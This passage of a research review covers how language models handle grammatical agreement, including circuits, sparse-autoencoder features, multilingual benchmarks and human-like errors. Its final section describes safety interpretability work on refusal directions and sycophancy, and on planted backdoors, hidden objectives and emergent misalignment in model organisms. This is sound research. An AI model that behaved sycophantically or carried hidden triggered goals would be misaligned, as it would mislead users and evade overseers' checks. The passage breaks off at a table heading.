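In GPT-2, the neurons' effects followed one of two patterns. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. XLNet, whose training presents words in many different orders, showed one pattern for all sentences. GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no effect, so the patterns came from training and not from the network's design.

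Total effects did not increase steadily with model size. DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, the two smallest of the five versions, had the largest effects when adverbs separated subject and verb, and GPT-2 Medium had the largest in most sentences with attractors. Larger models do get agreement right more often, but the total effect measures how strongly a model prefers one form, not how often it is right. The total effect is also an average of ratios, so it can depend heavily on a few sentences with extreme probabilities.

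The evidence for two mechanisms was indirect, because it came from how the effects varied across layers. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced the steps in more detail in Pythia-70m, a small Transformer. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, such as "plural noun".

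They found separate circuits (sets of connected components that together perform a task) for near and distant subjects. When the verb comes right after its subject, the subject's number (singular or plural) is already in the right place, so the model doesn't need attention to move it. When the subject is farther away, attention copies its number to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word immediately after the subject.

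This work also supports the idea that errors come from interference. In "The lawyers that the minister …", the next verb should agree with "minister", but Pythia-70m copies a plural signal from "lawyers" onto every word of the clause. Removing that signal from the last word eliminated much of the error. The division between near and distant subjects has now appeared in an LSTM and three Transformers, across three different methods, though XLNet is an exception.

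The finding that a couple of units largely control verb agreement has carried over less clearly. In larger versions of GPT-2, the effects were spread over more neurons and layers. In Pythia-70m's word representations alone, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight features that affected the verb. Some were strongest on plural words for people, others on objects or on words about art and religion. The larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b each had one dominant plural feature and a few weaker ones. A feature can involve many neurons, so grammatical number may be concentrated in one feature even when no single neuron represents it.

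### Is singular the default?

A model doesn't have to store singular and plural in the same way. It could predict a singular verb unless something indicates a plural. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found evidence for this in the Gulordava network. Their method splits every activation into a part β that comes from a chosen phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. It carries both parts through to the score *z* of each possible next word:

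$$z_t = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b$$

*D* is the matrix that converts activations into word scores, and *b* contains a constant for each word. The researchers could then discard one part and see which verb form scored higher without it.

They applied the same idea to the network's intercepts, the constants it adds for every input. For sentences like "The boy greets", the intercepts' contribution alone gave the right verb in 97.3% of cases with a singular subject but only 32.7% with a plural one. With that contribution removed, the figures were 69.7% and 100%. The intercepts thus favour singular verbs, and a plural verb depends on evidence from the subject. Frequency can't explain this, because the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

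The exact figures depend on how the method divides credit between parts that act together. In an earlier version of the calculation, accuracy for singular subjects without the intercepts was 7.7% instead of 69.7%. Both versions support a singular default, but neither reliably measures its strength.

Finlayson and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. GPT-2 always preferred the right verb more strongly when the subject was plural, and they suggested that plural might be the default, "as was found for LSTM LMs" in the 2019 paper. That paper reports a singular default. The GPT-2 result is compatible with a singular default too, because a default is what a model predicts without evidence, and a plural noun may provide very strong evidence.

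Solinsky and Pakhomov's results favour the singular default in newer models, but as a tendency in how models store number rather than a strict rule. Almost all the number features they found in the word representations of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b marked plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, marked singular ones. In Pythia and for most of Gemma's features, removing a plural feature from a plural noun changed the verb more than adding it to a singular noun did, but the reverse was true for Llama's main feature. For long relative clauses, Pythia also used some features that marked singular subjects.

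### Circuits shared between languages

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) tested whether Gemma 2B uses the same representation of grammatical number in English and Spanish, by patching activations between sentences. The model used very similar circuits for the two languages. One attention head encoded the subject's number along a particular direction, and later neurons used it to favour the matching verb. Changing the value along this direction flipped the predicted verb between singular and plural in both languages. Other Gemma models behaved similarly, but the experiment covered only one model family and two related languages.

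Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. For each language, they patched each attention head in turn and mapped how much it affected the verb ending, then correlated the maps within each model. The maps were more similar when both languages in a pair mark agreement on the verb than when only one does. English marks agreement only in forms such as "she speaks", and its maps were more like those of the marking languages for those forms.

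This is good evidence that models reuse some components, but it has limits. The prompts took the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense", so they may engage different circuits from ordinary sentences. The researchers kept only items that the model answered correctly. Their main comparison ignored whether a head promoted or suppressed the right ending, so two languages could look alike even if the same head had opposite effects in them.

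They also checked whether the shared heads attended to the same things, and found an average similarity of about 0.93. But they divided attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" received most of the attention in every group of languages. Many unrelated heads could look similar on such a coarse measure.

### When causal tests mislead

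Interventions fixed the main weakness of probes, but they have other weaknesses. Testing thousands of features one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate each feature's effect from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to build circuits for agreement from autoencoder features instead of whole neurons or attention heads.

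Solinsky and Pakhomov reused some of those agreement sentences and found that a gradient search can miss important features. In sentences like "The man in the park", their search found three features that made the model choose a plural verb. In sentences like "The man that the dog", it found only one of the three, although changing the other two by a realistic amount also had strong effects there. In Gemma and Llama, the search missed several important features, which they found only by testing every feature in the word representations.

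A large effect can be misleading too. In sentences where a clause separates the subject from its verb, the researchers added one Pythia-70m feature at the last word before the verb, and this strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But without the intervention, the feature's value followed the noun inside the clause, not the subject. The model *could* respond to the feature there but didn't normally use it to make the verb agree with a distant subject. The researchers therefore also required that a feature's ordinary values differ clearly between sentences with singular and plural subjects.

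Their autoencoders also failed completely on queries and keys, the activations that attention heads use to decide which earlier words to draw on. The autoencoders reconstructed these activations very accurately, which would normally count as a success. The researchers then removed 1,024 features one at a time from an important head's query. About 11.0% of the removals cut the flow of number information by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals of random directions. Without the random comparison, the researchers might have reported more than a hundred features as important.

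### Grammar as a benchmark for interpretability methods

Researchers could detect these mistakes because they knew the right answer for every sentence. They took the labels for their probes from the verb. Replacing "author" with "authors" always changed the correct verb to its other form, so they knew in advance what a successful intervention should do. The signal was also strong. In GPT-2, changing a subject next to its verb had total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, while an earlier study that applied the same method to gender bias reported effects below 250.

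Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used these advantages to compare interpretability methods. Their benchmark, *CausalGym*, adapts the grammatical tests in SyntaxGym. Each method has to find a direction in the activations, and its score depends on how strongly a change along that direction shifts the model's prediction. In tests on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, distributed alignment search did best, ahead of linear probes. This method learns a direction by trying out interventions, and Boguraev and colleagues later used it to look for a shared filler-gap mechanism.

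This ranking is informative, but it favours distributed alignment search, which optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures, whereas a probe optimises how well it can read a label. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, covers tasks outside grammar, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They report that distributed alignment search was again the best method for locating a specific piece of information, and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

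The correct verb is known, but nobody has an independent description of how Pythia computes agreement. A benchmark can therefore show whether a method changes the output, but not whether it found the process the model normally uses. Pythia's misleading plural feature would have scored well on such a test.

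## What carried over to other phenomena, languages and models?

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues predicted that a network good enough to handle agreement would probably also improve on other phenomena that depend on sentence structure. BLiMP made this testable by scoring the same model on many phenomena in the same way. The table shows Warstadt and colleagues' 2019 results for four models, as the percentage of pairs each model got right in seven of the twelve categories. Guessing would score 50%, and the last column shows how often individual people chose the intended sentence.

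| Category | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun agreement ("girls … themselves") | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("that chair") | 70.0 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| NPIs | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
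| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The Gulordava LSTM's success with subject-verb agreement extended to other kinds of agreement, but the model did no better than guessing on negative polarity items (NPIs) and syntactic islands. GPT-2 was within about 2 points of people on all three kinds of agreement, but 9 points behind on NPIs and 14 on islands.

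Even the filler-gap scores are less encouraging than they look. Every model tended to succeed when the unacceptable sentence lacked a required gap, and to fail when that sentence had a gap it shouldn't have, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model that linked fillers to gaps would pass both tests, whereas a general preference for "that" over "what" would produce the observed pattern.

Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the LSTM on different amounts of text. Each doubling of the text added about 6 points on reflexive pronouns, but only 0.8 on NPIs and 0.4 on islands. They calculated that if this trend continued, the network would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on NPIs and islands.

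Their GPT-2 scores show how unreliable that projection was. They estimated that GPT-2 had learned from about 8 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the LSTM's 83 million. At the LSTM's rate of improvement, that much extra text would have added about 5 points on NPIs and 2 or 3 on islands. GPT-2 scored 27 points higher than the LSTM on NPIs and 24 points higher on islands. It also had a different design and a different kind of training text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

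Newer models have narrowed the differences further, scoring high on English NPIs in Güven and colleagues' test and on islands in Yang and colleagues'. However, these tests used different sentences from BLiMP, which can change scores a great deal. GPT-2 scored 95% on Yang and colleagues' islands but 70.6% on BLiMP's. The version of GPT-2 is unlikely to explain this gap, since four versions of different sizes scored similarly in every BLiMP category. Some of the apparent difficulty of islands in 2019 therefore came from BLiMP's particular sentences.

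### Different designs, different strengths

Hu and colleagues took more care to separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training text. In 2020, they trained four kinds of neural network on 1 million to 42 million words from newspapers and gave them 34 grammatical tests. The best design depended on the kind of test. On NPIs and reflexive pronouns, design made little difference, and most of the models did poorly.

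Results on reflexive pronouns were poor in the 2020 tests, although the LSTM scored 91.7% on them in BLiMP. Most of the 2020 tests had stricter scoring, with several comparisons per item, so whether a phenomenon looks solved can depend on the benchmark.

Perplexity did not predict the results well either. After training on 42 million words, the recurrent neural network grammar had a higher perplexity than the ordinary LSTM (69.6 against 57.1) but did better on the grammatical tests overall. This extended what Kuncoro and colleagues had found for agreement to a much wider range of grammar.

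### Do different phenomena use the same units?

A model can score similarly on two phenomena even if it handles them in unrelated ways. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked inside seven Transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that respond to faces, which compares brain activity when people see faces with activity when they see other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead compared the models' activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

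For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they recorded the activation of every unit (one number in a layer's output) at the end of each sentence. They ignored whether the activation was positive or negative and compared its size in the two groups with Welch's *t*-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{good}} - \bar a_{\text{bad}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{good}}/n + s^2_{\text{bad}}/n}}$$

Here *ā* is the average size, *s*² is the variance and *n* is the number of sentences in each group. The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest *t*.

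They first checked that the method gave stable results. When they split a set in half and searched each half, the two searches shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the set, compared with 1% expected by chance. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap was then 1.03%, so the method wasn't just selecting units whose activations vary a lot.

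This control can't rule out that some units respond to a superficial difference between the good and bad sentences in a template, because its own two groups had no consistent difference of any kind. A comparison with three older collections of agreement sentences is more informative. Units from BLiMP's agreement sets overlapped with units from these collections by about 6% to 18%, well above chance but far below the overlap between two halves of one BLiMP set. Many of the units may therefore be specific to BLiMP's sentences.

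To find out whether the units affect the models' choices, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the units to zero and tested the models on new pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed a random 1% of units. Most of the drop came from Gemma (20.91 points) and Mistral (12.72). Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points in four other models and by 0.76 in DeepSeek.

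The advantage over random units also depended on the procedure:

| Procedure | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Set 1% of units to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The average value was a single number for all of a model's units. It was almost zero in five of the seven models, so the larger effect of random units in the third row probably comes mainly from Gemma and GPT-2. I think the causal evidence is strong for Gemma and Mistral, modest for four models and absent for DeepSeek.

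The researchers then compared the selected units across all 2,211 pairs of sets. The table shows the average overlap.

| Category | With sets in the same category | With other kinds of agreement | With all other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% | 22.1% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 23.2% | 9.5% |
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | 23.1% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
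| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2% | – | 5.2% |
| NPIs | 6.8% | – | 3.5% |
| Islands | 4.9% | – | 2.3% |

The three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models and that the models have no general-purpose grammar units.

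Two details weaken the case for a category of agreement. BLiMP's eight determiner-noun sets are close variants of each other, which inflates the 68.9%. More seriously, the researchers also looked for units that respond when a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence is replaced by another of similar length and frequency. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, which is less than the overlap between kinds of agreement but more than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to word changes in general.

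The low overlap among filler-gap sets may be compatible with the evidence of a shared filler-gap mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues searched for directions that can involve many units, while this method requires the same individual units to stand out. It also measures activity after the whole sentence, when a model may already have finished linking the filler to the gap. For NPIs, the two approaches give similar results, since Kumon and Yanaka also found that the important components differed between constructions.

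### From English to other languages

Linzen and colleagues' supervised LSTM got more than 99% of ordinary English agreement right. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, tried a similar task in Basque, where a verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object. Their LSTM read a whole sentence with the verb hidden and predicted whether each of these was singular, plural or absent. Its accuracy was 87.1% for the subjects of verbs that take an object, and 93.8% for the grammatical role that Basque uses both for objects and for the subjects of verbs that don't take one.

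Part of this difference comes from the task. Basque speakers often leave out the subject because the verb shows its number, so a model without access to the verb sometimes lacks the information to determine that number. The suffix "-ak" is also ambiguous, since it can mark a singular subject or a plural object. In sentences with only one verb and no "-ak", the two accuracies rose to 92.6% and 97.2%.

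Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They showed the network the verb, removed the suffixes from the nouns and had it restore the suffixes. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), it restored 80.5% of the "-ak" suffixes when the noun belonged to the nearest verb, but 70.2% when the noun belonged to another verb. This suggests that the network partly relied on the shortcut of using the nearest verb, though the researchers call the evidence tentative.

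Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison possible with *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a benchmark of over 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages. They generated the pairs automatically from texts in which linguists had marked the grammatical structure. This method only works if agreement is obligatory, so they first measured how often verbs match their subjects in each language. In Dutch, 98.9% of plural subjects that come before the verb have a plural verb. In Turkish only 16.1% do, because the plural ending is optional, so counting the singular verb as a mistake would be wrong.

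The best two of the 42 models, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B, both averaged 90.2%. Their scores depended heavily on how common a language is on the web:

| Model | English | Most common 10% of languages | Middle 30% | Least common 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 90.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 99.0% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 78.3% |

Small models trained on a single language did significantly better than Llama3-8B in 39 of the 70 languages that have such a model, and significantly worse in only 7. The large models' low scores therefore don't show that agreement in those languages is too hard to learn. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models do worse on a language when it makes up only a tiny part of their training text.

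Automatic generation can miss difficult constructions. *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models* (Táboas García and Wanner, 2025) instead used more than 5,000 examples written by linguists in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. A model's score is the probability it gives the correct form, divided by the combined probability of the correct and wrong forms. A model that gives the correct form a probability of 0.3 and the wrong form 0.1 scores 0.75. The best model for each language averaged above 0.9, and Russian was no harder than the other languages despite its six grammatical cases.

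Adding attractors usually made less difference than expected. The exception was sentences such as "The teacher left angry", where "angry" has to match "teacher" in number and gender. On these sentences in Russian, even Salamandra, the best multilingual model, scored only 0.52 with an attractor, which is close to an even split.

Similar scores in two languages also don't show whether a model handles both in the same way. Ferrando and Costa-jussà changed English and Spanish verbs by altering the same direction in Gemma 2B. Kryvosheieva and colleagues later searched for shared units in a newer Gemma model. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other phenomena. English showed the same pattern, with a larger difference.

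The reported figures don't support the claim that the pattern also holds in Chinese. Different kinds of Chinese agreement shared only 0.5% to 2.5% of their units, and chance alone would give 1%. Sets of units for the same kind of agreement overlapped by 9% to 32%. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the tests covered pronouns and classifiers, which are words used when counting nouns. The choice of classifier depends on meaning, such as an object's shape. Linguists can call all of this agreement, but Gemma doesn't seem to use one shared set of units for it.

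The researchers compared 57 languages, but only on subject-verb agreement. Pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units, with a correlation of 0.46. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8%, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Related languages also have similar words and endings, so grammar may not fully explain the overlap.

### What changed with design and size?

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers did not by itself improve grammar. On BLiMP, an LSTM and Transformer-XL trained on similar amounts of Wikipedia text scored 69.8% and 69.6% overall. The same sets were also hard for both models, with a correlation of 0.9 between their scores. Warstadt and colleagues inferred that the amount of training text mattered most.

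Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding that scores varied more with a network's design than with the amount of training text. Versions of GPT-2 that they trained on 14 million and 42 million words did about as well as the original, with less than 1% of its training data. But these versions used the original's vocabulary of word fragments, which was built from its much larger training text. When they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its grammatical scores dropped sharply, so their result doesn't show that the Transformer design alone made up for the smaller amount of text.

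The effect of model size also varied between studies. Versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters had almost the same overall BLiMP score. Táboas García and Wanner found only a weak effect of size among monolingual models, and one Spanish model with 12 million parameters scored 0.79. On MultiBLiMP, however, larger models were clearly better. Llama3-70B significantly outperformed the 8-billion-parameter version in 48 languages and was significantly worse in none.

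These results are easier to reconcile if size helps mainly where a model still has much to learn. The larger Llama did no better than the smaller one in English, where the smaller one already scored 99.4%, but it scored 4 points higher in the least common languages. The single-language models also differed in training text and method, which could have hidden an effect of size.

The further training that turns most models into chat assistants can also affect their grammar. Across the models in Jumelet and colleagues' study, it lowered agreement accuracy by about 3 points. Researchers who move from a base model to its chat version can't assume that even a well-established finding will be equally strong in both.

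### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

A model with human-like accuracy could still make very different errors from people. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen used LSTMs to simulate six experiments on human agreement errors. Like people, the networks made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones. They also reproduced the finding that an attractor can make an ungrammatical sentence seem acceptable but doesn't make a grammatical one seem wrong.

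The LSTMs did not reproduce two other human patterns. People are affected by how close an attractor is to the verb in the structure of the sentence, and by whether they think of a group as one thing or as several individuals. Training the LSTMs on grammatical labels as well as words made their errors more human-like in some experiments but not in others, and changing the training text also changed the pattern of errors. GPT-2 made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its errors were no more human-like.

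Wilson, Zhou and Frank's *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (2023) ran a similar comparison on 32 versions of T5, a Transformer that converts one text into another. They trained each version to turn past-tense sentences into the present, so that "The professor liked the dean" became "The professor likes the dean". English verbs other than "be" have the same past form for singular and plural subjects, so the past-tense verb didn't show which present form was correct. The training sentences had no nouns between the subject and verb, while the test sentences had up to two.

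Larger versions made fewer errors, and more training text usually helped. But among versions trained on simple English, such as speech to children, those trained on more text made more errors on some sentences with singular subjects and plural attractors.

The models' errors differed from human ones most clearly in sentences with two nouns between the subject and the verb. People make more mistakes in verb agreement after "The helicopter for the flights over the canyon" than after "The helicopter for the flight over the canyons". "Flights" is farther from the verb than "canyons" in word order but closer in grammatical structure, because "over the canyon" is part of the phrase about the flights. In these sentences, all 32 versions of T5 were instead misled more by the noun nearest the verb, and the difference was significant in 30.

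Some of the test sentences were ambiguous because the last phrase could also describe the first noun. Wilson and colleagues report that preliminary tests with the original human materials, which avoid this problem, gave essentially the same result.

Like people, most versions made more errors with plural attractors, but this may be partly an artefact. T5 can split "likes" into "like" and "s", and the scoring procedure supplied "like" before the model chose an ending. This could have hidden some errors with plural subjects. High accuracy on agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model processes sentences as people do.

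### How far each finding extends

| Finding | Where it held | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Models usually choose the right verb form | English and other languages with plenty of text, in LSTMs and Transformers | Less common languages in multilingual models; a supervised LSTM in Basque |
| Success on subject-verb agreement extends to other phenomena | Pronoun and determiner agreement in 2019; NPIs and islands in newer models, on some tests | NPIs and islands in the LSTM and Transformer-XL in 2019 |
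| Lower perplexity means better grammar | LSTMs of one design, in Gulordava and colleagues' experiments | Comparisons between designs |
| Larger models do better | LSTMs, T5 and multilingual models | GPT-2 on BLiMP; Llama3 in English, where it was already near 100% |
| Attractors cause errors | LSTMs, GPT-2, T5 and the models tested on MultiBLiMP | Small effect in Transformer-XL and in most of the Romance and Russian tests |
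| Different kinds of agreement share units | English, averaged over seven models; Russian in Gemma | Chinese in Gemma |
| Switching off a phenomenon's units harms performance on it | Strongly in Gemma and Mistral, modestly in four other models | DeepSeek |
| Models make human-like agreement errors | More errors with plural attractors, in LSTMs and most versions of T5 | The effect of an attractor's position in the sentence structure |

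## Which behaviours does alignment interpretability study now, and why those?

Interpretability researchers who work on AI safety now study three kinds of behaviour. Some are small language tasks chosen because they are easy to analyse. Others, such as refusal and sycophancy, arise in the ordinary training of chat assistants. The rest are behaviours that researchers deliberately train into model organisms.

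### Small tasks with a clear answer

The best-known small task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies this task because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". The algorithm is to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

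They scored GPT-2 Small by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, so

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

This is the same difference in surprisal as in the agreement tests, but measured in natural-logarithm units instead of bits. The average was 3.56, or about 5.1 bits, which corresponds to odds of 35 to 1 for the right name. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

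Researchers therefore know the right answer to each item, but they can't be certain which account of the model's internals is right. Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit performed most of the task but failed the most demanding of Wang and colleagues' tests.

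Later researchers nevertheless treat this circuit as the correct answer when they test new methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, report that the ten heads their method ranked highest all belong to it. This shows that two methods agree, which is weaker evidence than a match with a known mechanism. To have a mechanism they knew for certain, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a separate model to carry out the task with a circuit they had specified.

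Researchers have kept studying small tasks for a long time. Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, and their main results are still on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Three of their twelve tasks are versions of subject-verb agreement, including one from BLiMP. The others include comparing numbers and recalling capital cities.

Researchers give similar reasons for returning to indirect object identification. *Beyond Components* (2025) cites its "controlled structure and clear ground truth". In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) wanted a task with one-word answers, templates they could vary and a mix of successes and failures. They also wanted to compare their results with the published circuit. This last reason becomes stronger with each new study of the task.

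The need for one-word answers also limits which tasks and models researchers can use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes only arithmetic problems whose numbers are single tokens, because otherwise the circuit might combine arithmetic with the separate task of writing a number across several tokens. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers, so the arithmetic experiments use only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

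Scores on even this simple task depend on the procedure. When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 Small write the next word, it got 92% right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did the same with 300 prompts of their own and measured 79.7%. In their test, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Both tests count any word except the right name as an error, while Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, which may account for part of the difference from their result.

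Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked inside the model for the cause of the failures. The autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature had apparently just detected the word.

Familiar tasks are also poor tests of AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts and refers to published work on it. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may be remembering it.

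Mueller and colleagues deliberately split *MIB*'s four tasks between two that researchers had studied extensively (indirect object identification and arithmetic) and two that they had not (multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions). They were concerned that repeated work on the same tasks could produce methods that suit only those tasks. GPT-2 Small got at most 10% right on every task except indirect object identification, so broadening the tasks also meant using newer models.

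### Behaviours that ordinary training produces

Developers train chat models to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) chose to study refusal because it matters more as models gain the ability to act in the world, and because its mechanism was poorly understood. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Since these phrases don't indicate whether the rest of the response is harmful, they also used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each response as safe or unsafe.

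When researchers explain how a model refuses requests, they have no known correct answer to check the explanation against. Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and concluded that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal more broadly, to include declining requests that lack necessary information or require abilities the model doesn't have, and declining harmless requests by mistake.

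Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of such prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. They infer that the choice of direction mainly affects how a model refuses, for example by citing a policy or asking for details. Both papers can therefore be right about the interventions they tested, but the earlier one describes only part of what people call refusal.

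Researchers study sycophancy because it is common and can mislead people. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, add that its mechanism remains largely unresolved. Sycophancy is harder to score than refusal because the word covers several behaviours. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three existing tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

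| Test | What counts as sycophantic | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Perez | Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

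All three models became less sycophantic on the first test and more sycophantic on the other two. The base-model figures are less certain, because base models often produce incoherent answers, which Yang and colleagues discarded. Still, two researchers who each used only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions.

Yang and colleagues chose these models because their developers had released a copy from each stage of training, along with nearly all the training data. This let them test the usual explanation for sycophancy, that it comes from training on human preferences between pairs of responses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports that explanation with evidence that, in one set of preference data, answers were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's beliefs.

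In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After training on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also weakens the usual explanation. It reports that people prefer slightly more validating responses on average, but often prefer them most strongly where agreement is appropriate.

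Chen and colleagues studied the mechanism of sycophancy in a narrow case where answers can be checked. They asked a model multiple-choice science questions with and without a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the statement and incorrectly with it. As a control, they swapped the letters of two choices, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion.

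In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, information about the user's opinion began to affect the answer around layer 12, while the model retrieved the answer only after layer 16. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion's effect to a small set of attention heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible. Because Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the model gave in, their account doesn't explain how the model resists on others.

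Other work also suggests that sycophancy has several mechanisms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that researchers can separately control unwarranted agreement, genuine agreement and praise. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) traces one mode of sycophancy to identifiable attention heads but finds more distributed mechanisms behind two others. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), researchers still poorly understand how training changes a model's internals to produce sycophancy.

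### Behaviours that researchers plant

Researchers have no known answer against which to check an explanation of refusal or sycophancy. Trained model organisms partly solve this problem, because the researchers know what they planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as simplified stand-ins for naturally arising undesired behaviours that are hard to study from a model's outputs alone.

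Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective, and Cywiński and colleagues (2025) planted secret words. Betley and colleagues (2025) and Turner and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other situations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours.

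| Planted behaviour | What the model does | How researchers score it |
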